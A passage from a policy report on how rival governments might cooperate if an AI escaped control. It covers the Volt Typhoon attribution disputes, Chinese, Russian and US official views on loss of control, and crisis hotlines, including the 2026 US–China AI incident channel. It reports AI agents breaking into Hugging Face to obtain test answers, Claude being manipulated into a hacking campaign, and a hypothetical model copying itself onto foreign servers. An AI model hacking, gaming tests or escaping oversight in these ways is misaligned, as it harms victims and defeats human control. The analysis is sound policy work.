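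That is good evidence of what the hackers were preparing to do, but it doesn't identify them. CVERC seized on this gap in *Volt Typhoon* (April 2024), complaining that the 2023 announcements had called the group Chinese without explaining how anyone knew. The complaint was reasonable, although intelligence agencies often keep their best evidence secret to avoid revealing how they got it.

CVERC then concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely a criminal gang. It searched VirusTotal, a Google service that analyses suspicious files, for 29 malware samples that the Americans and their allies had published, and found 13. VirusTotal linked those 13 to five internet addresses, all of which also appeared in research by ThreatMon, an American security company, on Dark Power, a criminal group that encrypts victims' files and demands a ransom.

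CVERC also accused American agencies and companies of inventing the Volt Typhoon threat to win money, based on the timing of the American announcements. On 31 January 2024, five days before the president's budget request was due, American security chiefs had warned Congress about Volt Typhoon, and the Justice Department had announced that it had removed malware connected with the group from hundreds of routers. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, repeated the Dark Power explanation on the day the findings came out, according to Global Times (2024), a state-run newspaper.

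The link to Dark Power was weak. Unrelated programs can contact the same address, for example because they both use a popular online service. VirusTotal had linked one of the five addresses to all 13 files, as would be expected if the address belonged to either a gang's server or a very common service. CVERC did not rule out a common service.

The companies whose research CVERC had used rejected its conclusion. In The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*, John Fokker of the security company Trellix said his company's work did not support a connection between the two groups. ThreatMon had published the five addresses and later removed them. CVERC had found them hidden behind the picture on the back cover of ThreatMon's document, and in July 2024 it cited an anonymous source who claimed that American intelligence had forced the company to remove them. In The Record's *Chinese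 cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*, ThreatMon's chief technology officer, Gökhan Yüceler, denied this and said the company had removed the addresses because further analysis suggested they might be wrong.

CVERC's third set of findings, in October, relied on Marble and on leaked NSA documents. SentinelLABS's *China's Influence Ops* describes it as a rehash of old leaks that provides no new evidence about Volt Typhoon. The leaks show that the US has spied on other countries on a huge scale, but not that it broke into its own water utilities and blamed China.

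### The Geneva meeting

Chinese officials may have been more candid in private. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a secret meeting with members of the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva the previous December. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the Journal's account that the remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous," but that most of the Americans took them as a tacit admission and a warning. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) also cites the Journal's report that no Chinese official directly stated that China was responsible.

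This account comes from unnamed people on the American side, who might have heard what they expected to hear. China's foreign ministry called it a "distortion of facts," according to the *Global Times*. But if the account is roughly right, Beijing was privately using the intrusions to deter Washington while publicly calling them an American invention.

SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reports that the Americans also mentioned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had captured senior officials' calls and text messages. They concentrated on Volt Typhoon because they regarded Salt Typhoon as similar to the US's own spying. A rogue AI in a foreign network might look like either kind of operation, and a government would react much more strongly if the AI had reached a power grid than if it had only copied messages.

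### China's charges against the NSA

China has made similar accusations. In September 2022 CVERC and the Chinese security company 360 accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has links to the Chinese military. They matched some of the tools to ones leaked from the NSA years earlier, and found that the hackers worked American office hours and took American holidays off. Western companies publish the same kind of circumstantial evidence about Chinese hackers. It is stronger than the Dark Power argument, although a careful impostor could imitate working hours.

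In April 2025, police in Harbin, which had hosted that year's Asian Winter Games, offered a reward for help catching three people they accused of carrying out cyberattacks on the Games for the NSA. The police said little about how they had identified the three.

That October, China's Ministry of State Security claimed to have solid evidence that the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. It said the NSA had been preparing for large-scale sabotage, almost the same accusation Washington makes against Volt Typhoon. Lin Jian complained that the US had never responded to the charge (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*).

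The documents Edward Snowden leaked independently support the general charge that the NSA hacks Chinese networks. They describe the agency breaking into the computers of Chinese hackers, an operation Buchanan used to show how defence can look like attack. Outsiders have much less evidence with which to judge the three specific accusations, because China holds most of it, just as the United States holds most of the evidence about Volt Typhoon.

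In July 2026, after the US and Paraguay complained of Chinese hacking, Lin accused the US of spreading false information (Global Times' *China opposes spreading false cybersecurity information for political purposes* (2026)). On 26 August the US Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized web domains belonging to two hacking platforms, which they linked to a Chinese state-sponsored group known as QTFY. The next day Lin said that the statement "lacks factual evidence" and urged Washington to give up double standards and work with China (Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026)).

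Beijing would probably answer in the same way if Washington publicly accused it of misusing an escaped model.

### An AI under human orders

AI entered these disputes in November 2025, when Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its model Claude to spy on about 30 organisations around the world. The hackers broke into a few of them. They had persuaded Claude that it was working for a security company and testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making only a few important decisions.

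Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state was behind the operation. But it published no indicators of compromise, and outside researchers complained that they couldn't check its findings. Beijing didn't accept the accusation.

Much like Hugging Face in July 2026, the victims of this 2025 campaign would have seen an AI agent working very fast with little sign of a person directing it. Nobody had ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but people had chosen the targets of the 2025 campaign, and Anthropic knew this from the accounts those people used.

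The campaign makes a model's country of origin weaker evidence of its operator's nationality. If Anthropic was right, Chinese hackers attacked foreign organisations with an American model. Russian hackers might likewise use an American model against China. If Beijing found the model in its networks, Washington could honestly deny any part in the attack but be unable to prove its innocence.

### Reactions to the 2026 incidents

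No Chinese or Russian official appears to have claimed publicly that the 2026 break-ins by AI agents were a cover for an American attack, although a remark in a minor outlet would be easy to miss. Media in both countries treated the break-ins as failures of control. In September InoSMI, a Russian site that translates the foreign press, ran a *Wall Street Journal* story about OpenAI agents' part in a May attack on RubyGems, a service for programmers, under a headline about AI getting out of control. In Hong Kong, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) emphasised the Chinese model that Hugging Face used in its investigation.

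Russian officials expressed the same view or played down the danger. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, thought AI was likely to do harm and blamed corporate greed for the lack of an international agreement, RT reported. In October, foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova responded to predictions of doom from superhuman AI by saying that nothing terrible or irreversible had happened, according to Sputnik.

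This is mildly encouraging, because both governments could have alleged a disguised attack and seem not to have done so. But it was an easy test. The known victims were mostly American companies and an Australian government agency, so neither Beijing nor Moscow had been attacked or had to decide whether to let Americans help. Stories about American companies losing control of their products also suited both governments without any claim of a disguised attack.

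### Accepting an account without admitting it

A public denial reveals very little about what a government believes. Suppose Beijing would always deny a hacking charge if it were innocent and would deny it 99 times in 100 if it were guilty. A denial should then lower an observer's odds that it was guilty by only 1 percent. A government's dismissal of a rival's evidence also reveals very little, since it could have political reasons to reject evidence it finds convincing.

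This leaves some room for cooperation. In the three-country case, Beijing could privately accept Washington's account, delete the copies on Chinese servers and tell reporters that the Americans had invented the story. Washington would get most of what it wanted if it could tolerate being publicly accused of lying. It would make this easier by sending Beijing its evidence privately before announcing anything, because a public accusation would press Beijing to respond publicly.

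Beijing couldn't act so quietly if containing the AI meant cutting network links for a day. Chinese officials would have to explain the disruption to the public after years of accusing American agencies and companies of inventing cyber threats to win bigger budgets. They could easily extend that accusation to AI companies that warn about their own products. American officials would face a similar problem if the escaped model were Chinese, because they would be asking Congress and the public to trust a warning from a government they accuse of preparing to sabotage American power and water supplies.

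## What the Chinese, Russian and American governments say about losing control of AI

A government that thought an AI could never escape its makers would have little reason to believe a rival that reported an escape. Officials in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have all talked about keeping AI under control, but they have often meant different things. Some were worried about a rogue AI that nobody can stop, while others were worried about terrorists getting hold of a dangerous capability or about depending on technology that a foreign rival can switch off.

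### China

Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must be safe, reliable and "controllable." According to the Carnegie Endowment, the context suggested that they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology more than the technical safety of the systems. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments from July 2026, that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An official who asked for controllable AI might have wanted a chatbot that followed the party line or ran on Chinese chips.

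The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for AI to stay under human control and for technology that people can review, monitor and trace. It also opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain, a complaint about American export controls. Two weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, but Russia did not. The declaration mentions "unintended issues of control," meaning systems that don't do what people intended.

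China's fullest treatment of losing control of AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator, issued the first version in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that this version already included self-aware AI beyond human control as an extreme case, but worked more like a declaration. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* also lists foreign export restrictions on chips and software, such as those imposed by the United States, as a safety risk.

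The second version, from September 2025, describes the AI itself in more detail. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes its description of an AI that makes a sudden leap in intelligence, gathers outside resources, copies itself and seeks power, "thereby creating risks of vying with humanity for control." This is close to the three-country case, so a Chinese official who wanted to take Washington's warning seriously could cite Beijing's own guidance. But the passage also describes the AI as developing self-awareness, which a rogue AI doesn't need. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only looking for the answers to a test. An official who expected a conscious machine might mistake a case like that for ordinary hacking.

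*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These would help a developer stop its own system but would do little about copies that had already moved to somebody else's servers.

The same document also uses *shikong*, the Chinese term for loss of control, to warn of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists might obtain from an AI model. In that case the model does what its user asks, and the danger comes from the user.

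In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS, the military lawyer Li Qiang finds no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI. He proposes that control is lost when a system fails to operate according to human objectives, or when people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. Most software errors would meet the first condition, which makes it much broader than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

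Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also organises or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. If a government had been directing a model's hacking and the model then attacked a target nobody had chosen, the government would have overall control but not effective control. If the model were American, Washington could cite the narrower test to argue that it had lost control, and Beijing could cite the broader one to disagree.

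### The emergency plan and Xi's speeches

Foreign researchers often cite China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 as a sign that Beijing takes the danger seriously. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Karson and Koh describe it similarly in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

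The plan's text, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full, mentions AI security only once, at the end of a long list of things officials must monitor, after the weather, earthquakes, infectious diseases, unusual financial activity and data security. The plan's list of emergencies includes cybersecurity and data security incidents but not AI security. The plan doesn't define AI security, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the entry could refer to a runaway model, a hacked one or a chatbot that spreads banned material.

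Some of the plan's general rules would still matter if an AI escaped. Officials must raise the response level decisively for improbable but extreme events. They should normally hold a press conference within 24 hours of a serious emergency that kills many people or causes wide public concern. In the three-country case, Chinese officials might therefore have to explain the incident in public before their engineers could tell whether Washington's account was true.

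The Communist Party's leaders discussed AI at two study sessions in the following months. In February 2025 they treated its risks as a public security issue, alongside disaster prevention and food safety, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) describes the April session, where Xi stressed the need for better Chinese chips and software, and called for AI laws and risk monitoring.

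Xi has since become more explicit. On 30 January 2026 he told the party's leaders to prepare for "technological loss of control" (*jishu shikong*), along with ethical failures and the misuse of data. The speech was about future industries in general, including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain implants and robots that use AI, so the phrase may not refer specifically to AI. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other new technologies was increasingly apparent (Hubei Daily, 2026). Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong."

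Nine days later, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that as AI advanced, governments must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control." Arcesati calls this his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. Xi spoke four days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so he can't have been responding to the news that an American company was to blame.

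In the same speech, Xi asked countries to oppose overstretching national security in AI and putting one country's security above another's. Chinese officials regularly make this complaint about American technology restrictions. Washington would have to make its request to a government that holds both views.

Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share Western safety researchers' particular worry that a capable system might pursue aims its makers never gave it. She points to an essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published a day before the speech, which suggested a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment and power. But Chinese regulators kept returning to loss of control. AI Safety in China (2026) reported in September that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks and that TC260 had issued a third version of its framework.

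### Russia

Russian leaders have mostly worried about depending on foreign AI. The national AI strategy that President Vladimir Putin approved in 2019 and revised in 2024 includes technological sovereignty among its principles, meaning that Russia should be sufficiently independent in AI and mainly use its own technology. Another principle calls for preventing and reducing the harmful effects of AI, which is general enough to cover a rogue AI but doesn't mention one.

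Putin's own remarks have the same emphasis. In 2017 he said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2023 he complained that Western models ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture. At a conference in Moscow in November 2025 he said that Russia could not allow critical dependence on foreign systems, and called this a matter of state, technological and even moral sovereignty.

In a February 2024 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Putin compared AI with nuclear weapons. He said that nuclear states had begun to negotiate once they felt their existence was at risk, and that the time for an international agreement on AI would come when people realised that its uncontrolled development was a threat. This is very close to the argument that a shared danger would bring rivals together, but Putin was describing a realisation that had not yet happened.

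Other Russian officials have since shown few signs of concern about losing control of AI. When the UN Security Council first discussed AI, in July 2023, the Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyanskiy questioned whether the subject belonged there and suggested that experts might need several years to discuss it. In October 2026, Maria Zakharova dismissed predictions of doom, which suggests that Moscow's attitude had changed little.

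Russia has also resisted international rules on military AI. In December 2024, it and North Korea were the only countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. Russian diplomats have argued that each state should decide for itself how humans should control its weapons. A government with that view would be reluctant to let others judge whether it had lost control of a system.

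An American model running without permission on Russian servers would still fit the Russian government's fear of foreign technology. Officials could want it removed even if they didn't believe that an AI could go rogue. They might act quickly against the copies they found without telling the US government.

### The United States

At the Geneva talks in May 2024, American officials were the ones raising the danger of runaway AI. Washington's tone changed when President Trump returned to office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

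Kratsios rejected a kind of institution, which didn't rule out an emergency agreement between governments. Joint disconnection would require three states to act at once, but it wouldn't need a central authority. Vance's remark, however, was about the danger itself, and a Chinese official who had heard it might wonder why the same administration was suddenly warning of an escaped AI.

The administration changed its position again in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Karson and Koh think this prompted a new approach to the most advanced models, which led to an executive order strengthening government oversight of them. They add that Mythos also greatly concerned Chinese experts on AI risk.

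Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, explained the new position during the May summit in Beijing. According to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), the two sides planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent's worry was about who might use a model. He also said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance," that the two countries would probably not be talking if China were ahead, and that the US would put its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world." To Chinese listeners, this would sound much like the practice Xi criticised two months later.

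American lawmakers have dealt more directly with AI that acts on its own. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that the phrase "loss of control" appears in California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, and in a Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Hugging Face break-in would not have met the first definition, because nobody was hurt.

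### What each government would recognise

The official texts differ in what people might lose control of, and in how much force they have.

| Text | What people might lose control of | Force |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI framework, second version (2025) | An AI that copies itself and seeks power; weapons knowledge that reaches extremists | Guidance |
| China's emergency plan (2025) | "AI security," undefined | Officials must monitor it |
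| Xi's speech in Shanghai (2026) | AI | Political direction |
| Russia's AI strategy (2019, revised 2024) | Russia's supply of AI, if it depends on foreigners | Presidential decree |
| Bessent's remarks (May 2026) | Powerful models, if non-state actors exploit them | Statement of policy |
| California's SB 53 (2026) | An advanced model, if someone is killed or injured | State law |

The American and Chinese governments agree most clearly on the risk of terrorists and criminals obtaining dangerous AI capabilities. If a gang stole an American model and ran it on Chinese servers, both governments' existing statements would cover the problem. If the model escaped by itself, China's framework would describe the event better than Bessent's statements in May.

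Washington could warn of both loss of control and misuse, since a criminal or terrorist might find and use an escaped copy on a rented server. This would give Chinese officials who doubt that AI can act on its own another reason to delete the copy. With Moscow, the better argument might be that a foreign system had entered Russian networks, although that would also raise the question of who had sent it.

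### What followed from the words

Few of these statements have led to duties, funding or practice. Sheehan and Singer stress that China's framework isn't binding, and that the party's binding rules on AI have mainly covered politically sensitive content. They also expect China to turn such guidance into standards much faster than the US does. Ten days after the framework's second version came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. It published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies the same month. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines cover three types of incident, including harmful or illegal content, and don't explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. But they set up procedures and lines of communication that officials could use in a worse emergency.

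China's emergency plan requires the departments responsible for particular emergencies to hold regular drills. AI security isn't on the plan's list of emergencies, so it isn't clear that any department has to rehearse for a rogue AI. The plan also sets aside no money for a rogue AI, leaving funding to ordinary budgets.

The American record has similar gaps. Karson and Koh report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, has agreements to test the main American developers' models before release. After Mythos, the Treasury worked with the 11 largest banks to repair their software, and Bessent said it would do the same with smaller ones. These repairs would make the banks harder for a rogue AI to break into, but their purpose was to protect against human attackers. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, points out that no federal plan covers what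 happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran two exercises with companies in 2024, but these simulated cybersecurity incidents involving AI, a narrower problem than a system nobody can stop.

Russia has bought internet filtering equipment and tested disconnecting whole regions, which would be useful against a rogue AI. It did this because it feared foreign governments, and the officials who ran the tests may never have considered a rogue AI.

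A government can be sincerely concerned about losing control of AI and still prepare little for it. The Biden administration raised runaway AI with China in 2024, when it had little to gain by pretending to worry, and the US still had no federal plan two years later. A statement's audience may be better evidence of sincerity. Sheehan and Singer think the Chinese framework was mainly for domestic readers, partly because officials released it during China's own cybersecurity week and took a different AI initiative to the UN the following week. They take the domestic focus as a sign that the framework reflects real thinking in Beijing. Xi also gave his January warning to a domestic audience of party leaders, and the party's journal published it months later.

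Xi's July speech is weaker evidence because it was also meant for foreigners. Even so, its line about forestalling loss of control doesn't seem to have been the main message for them. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), an English summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, leaves out the line, though it keeps the call for AI to stay under human control. If Beijing had adopted the phrase only to impress Western governments, the ministry would probably have kept it. But the summary is much shorter than the speech, and its editors may just have cut the closing remarks.

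### Since Geneva

The Chinese delegation in Geneva treated runaway AI as an academic question, perhaps partly because Beijing had sent foreign policy specialists. Four months later, TC260 published its first framework, which raised the risk of AI becoming self-aware.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, offers another explanation in the DigiChina collection. While Chinese models lagged, officials in Beijing saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate how companies used them. As Chinese models approached the most advanced American ones, Beijing began to say more about safety. Lu isn't sure whether this is conviction or opportunism, since a country that wants to lead in AI gains from appearing responsible. Either motive would give Beijing a reason to respond to a credible warning. But a government that cared only about appearances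 would have less reason to take burdensome steps that nobody abroad could see, such as searching its own networks.

Unofficial contacts may have helped. Xiao and colleagues report that the Track II dialogues have covered loss of control and the two sides have produced three reports on AI terminology. There is much less on the official record. Xinhua's report on the September 2026 talks in New York, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had only one sentence about AI, even though the two governments agreed on an incident channel that month.

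Washington and Beijing have also differed in how seriously they take the risk. In 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, was writing about machines that compete with people for control while Vice President Vance was mocking concern about safety. But a Chinese delegation that dismissed runaway AI as academic would now be contradicting its own president.

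## Whether crisis hotlines are answered, and the 2026 US–China AI incident channel

China's president now speaks of the risk of losing control of AI, so a warning from Washington about a rogue AI would no longer sound absurd in Beijing. The warning would still have to reach an official who understood it and had the authority to act. Rival governments have run crisis hotlines since 1963, and the record of those hotlines gives some idea of whether a warning would reach such an official.

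### Lines for leaders, generals and duty officers

The oldest crisis hotline connects Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two leaders' messages took hours to transmit and translate, and in June 1963 their governments agreed to link the capitals by teleprinter. They chose text over a telephone so that each leader could write in his own language and nobody would have to reply immediately. Operators test the line every hour with harmless material such as passages from literature.

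President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first used the Washington–Moscow hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Johnson wrote to Kosygin that the planes were going only to investigate, and asked him to let the right people know. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Washington would want similar help in an AI emergency, when it would be trying to convince a rival that an alarming event was not an attack, but Johnson's request was a small one, since Kosygin only had to pass on a message.

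The leaders' line between Beijing and Washington dates from 1998 and has a worse record. Karson and Koh report that calls on it went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. After the Belgrade bombing, President Clinton waited about a week to speak to President Jiang Zemin. Washington wanted to explain that outdated maps had caused the bombing by mistake, which many Chinese people never believed. Beijing therefore left the line unanswered when Washington wanted to say that the harm was unintended, and Washington would be saying the same about an escaped AI.

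The US and Chinese defence ministries have had their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. A call requires 48 hours' notice. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several military talks. It did not formally suspend the link but, in Karson and Koh's account, made it effectively unusable. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked for a call the same day, and China declined.

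Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and opened them the next year. Duty officers staff the centres day and night and exchange written messages in fixed formats. Before a long-range missile test, for example, one centre sends the other the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. The American centre has a State Department director and a military deputy.

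Some of this traffic has continued during the war in Ukraine. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending the notifications it required, and the United States later withheld many of its own. The treaty expired in February 2026 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). But Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. On 20 November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the two presidents' secure line was not in use. The next day Russia fired a new ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, about half an hour after notifying Washington through the risk reduction centres.

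### Why routine messages get through

Taking a president's call is a political act. Until a government has settled on a position, its leader is safer not answering than improvising. Refusing a call is also an easy way to show anger. If Jiang had picked up at once in 1999, many Chinese people would have thought he was accepting the American excuse.

A launch notice requires no such decision. A duty officer acknowledges it, and nobody takes that as forgiveness. Both sides also benefit from continuing the exchange, because without it each could mistake the other's missile test for an attack. The daily traffic shows that the equipment works and familiarizes staff with ordinary messages.

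This comparison may be unfair to hotlines, though. Moscow replied in the 1967 emergency, and the calls that failed were all to Beijing, so the failures may have more to do with how Chinese leaders handle a crisis than with the kind of line. Routine traffic can also stop, as it did when Russia wanted to retaliate over New START.

Launch notices are also a poor test of the most important messages in an AI emergency, because they announce the sender's own plans and require nothing of the recipient. A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow is a closer precedent. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner also had to make every effort to render it harmless. A similar rule for AI would not be enough in the three-country case, because the copies would be on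 Chinese and Russian servers.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A National Security Council official and a State Department envoy for new technology led the US delegation, and the foreign ministry department that handles North America led China's. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks and the envoy's post both lapsed when President Trump took office.

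Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the talks did not last because they were run by generalists rather than by institutions with technical knowledge of the most advanced models and authority over those models. The Carnegie Endowment's account is more favorable to the American side, describing talks in which American technical experts met with Chinese diplomats.

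The talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but Washington issued no matching statement. The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), citing China's commerce ministry. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that around the same time the US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

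The two governments announced their agreement in separate texts at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
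| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text kept the ordinary term. This probably makes no difference to the leaders, but it could mislead a duty officer. AI researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, and an officer who took the word in that sense could decide that a weaker model's escape was not an "SI incident."

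The date was a bigger problem, because it is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced a separate date for the dialogue.

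Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which says Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The article does not mention the channel. Trump told NBC that the two had discussed superintelligence and thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails," but that "we didn't get into the definition," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

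The leaders discussed the subject in November, but neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the dialogue that month or said that the channel was working. Officials may have met quietly around the summit, and a new line between rivals could reasonably take more than two months to set up. Still, a government dealing with an escaped model in early December 2026 could not have counted on the channel.

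### What the agreement left open

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November the two governments had not explained who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It also summarises Christopher LaRoche's objection in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could still misread a technical event as an attack unless the two share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

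The 2026 break-ins by AI agents show how much depends on the threshold for reporting incidents. Most of the 44 incidents of misbehaving agents that METR counted would not interest a foreign government. If Washington reported them all, Chinese officials would soon stop reading the reports carefully, and some might suspect that the reports were meant to keep them busy. If it reported only incidents that had already killed someone, an escaped model might have weeks to spread before anyone sent a warning.

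Staffing is difficult because neither government has an agency suited to the job. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap," in which the officials who know most about testing advanced models have little power and those with power know much less. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the main developers' models by voluntary agreement but has no control over what they release. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic. China divides responsibility for AI among several ministries, the internet regulator, the security services and the military.

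In practice, the Treasury has led for the United States because Bessent runs the trade negotiations that produced the dialogue. This gives the channel a sponsor close to the president, but Bessent has a small staff and the Treasury has traditionally done little work on AI. The Treasury's lead also ties the channel to trade. The US announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. Beijing could retaliate for a measure like that by no longer answering the AI line, as it did with the defence link in 2022.

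Bessent has spoken of notifying the other side swiftly, but a promise to send alerts doesn't cover how the recipient responds. The White House may be reluctant to promise more. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance." A rule requiring the United States to shut down servers whenever Beijing sent an alert would be hard to reconcile with that.

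### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's design

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published provisional recommendations for such a channel after the May summit but before the governments agreed to build one. They propose a voluntary line between civilian agencies that would carry only technical facts about incidents, not attribution, exchanges of intelligence or wider arguments about AI policy.

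The channel would run between civilian agencies because of the defence link's record, since governments often cut off military contacts first when they want to protest. The State Department, which already hosts the American end of the nuclear centres, would lead on the American side, with technical support from CAISI. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator, which has its own technical staff and is close to the country's leaders. Karson and Koh also suggest that the Cyberspace Administration could lead, so that warnings reached technical experts immediately. This might be better, as a diplomat passing on a list of network addresses would add a delay and perhaps mistakes.

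The channel would be voluntary, with neither government having to accept enforceable duties or give the other an advantage. One American fear is that Beijing would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both sides to feel about equally threatened, so neither can treat the channel as a favour to the other. They see signs of this in Chinese concern about Anthropic's Mythos model and in Xi's remarks on loss of control.

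The ban on attribution has a practical purpose, because Beijing has publicly rejected American hacking accusations for years and an accusatory message would invite the same reaction. If a message said only that a certain model was running at a certain address, Beijing could act on it without endorsing any American account of how the model got there. The rule would also protect Washington, which could warn China early without first establishing who was to blame.

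Officials would also use the channel for regular exchanges between emergencies, to keep it working and the staff familiar with each other. The need for regular use is the main lesson from the nuclear centres. The proposal has three tiers, which determine when governments use the channel and how it operates. It also borrows the distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Karson and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like a legal duty.

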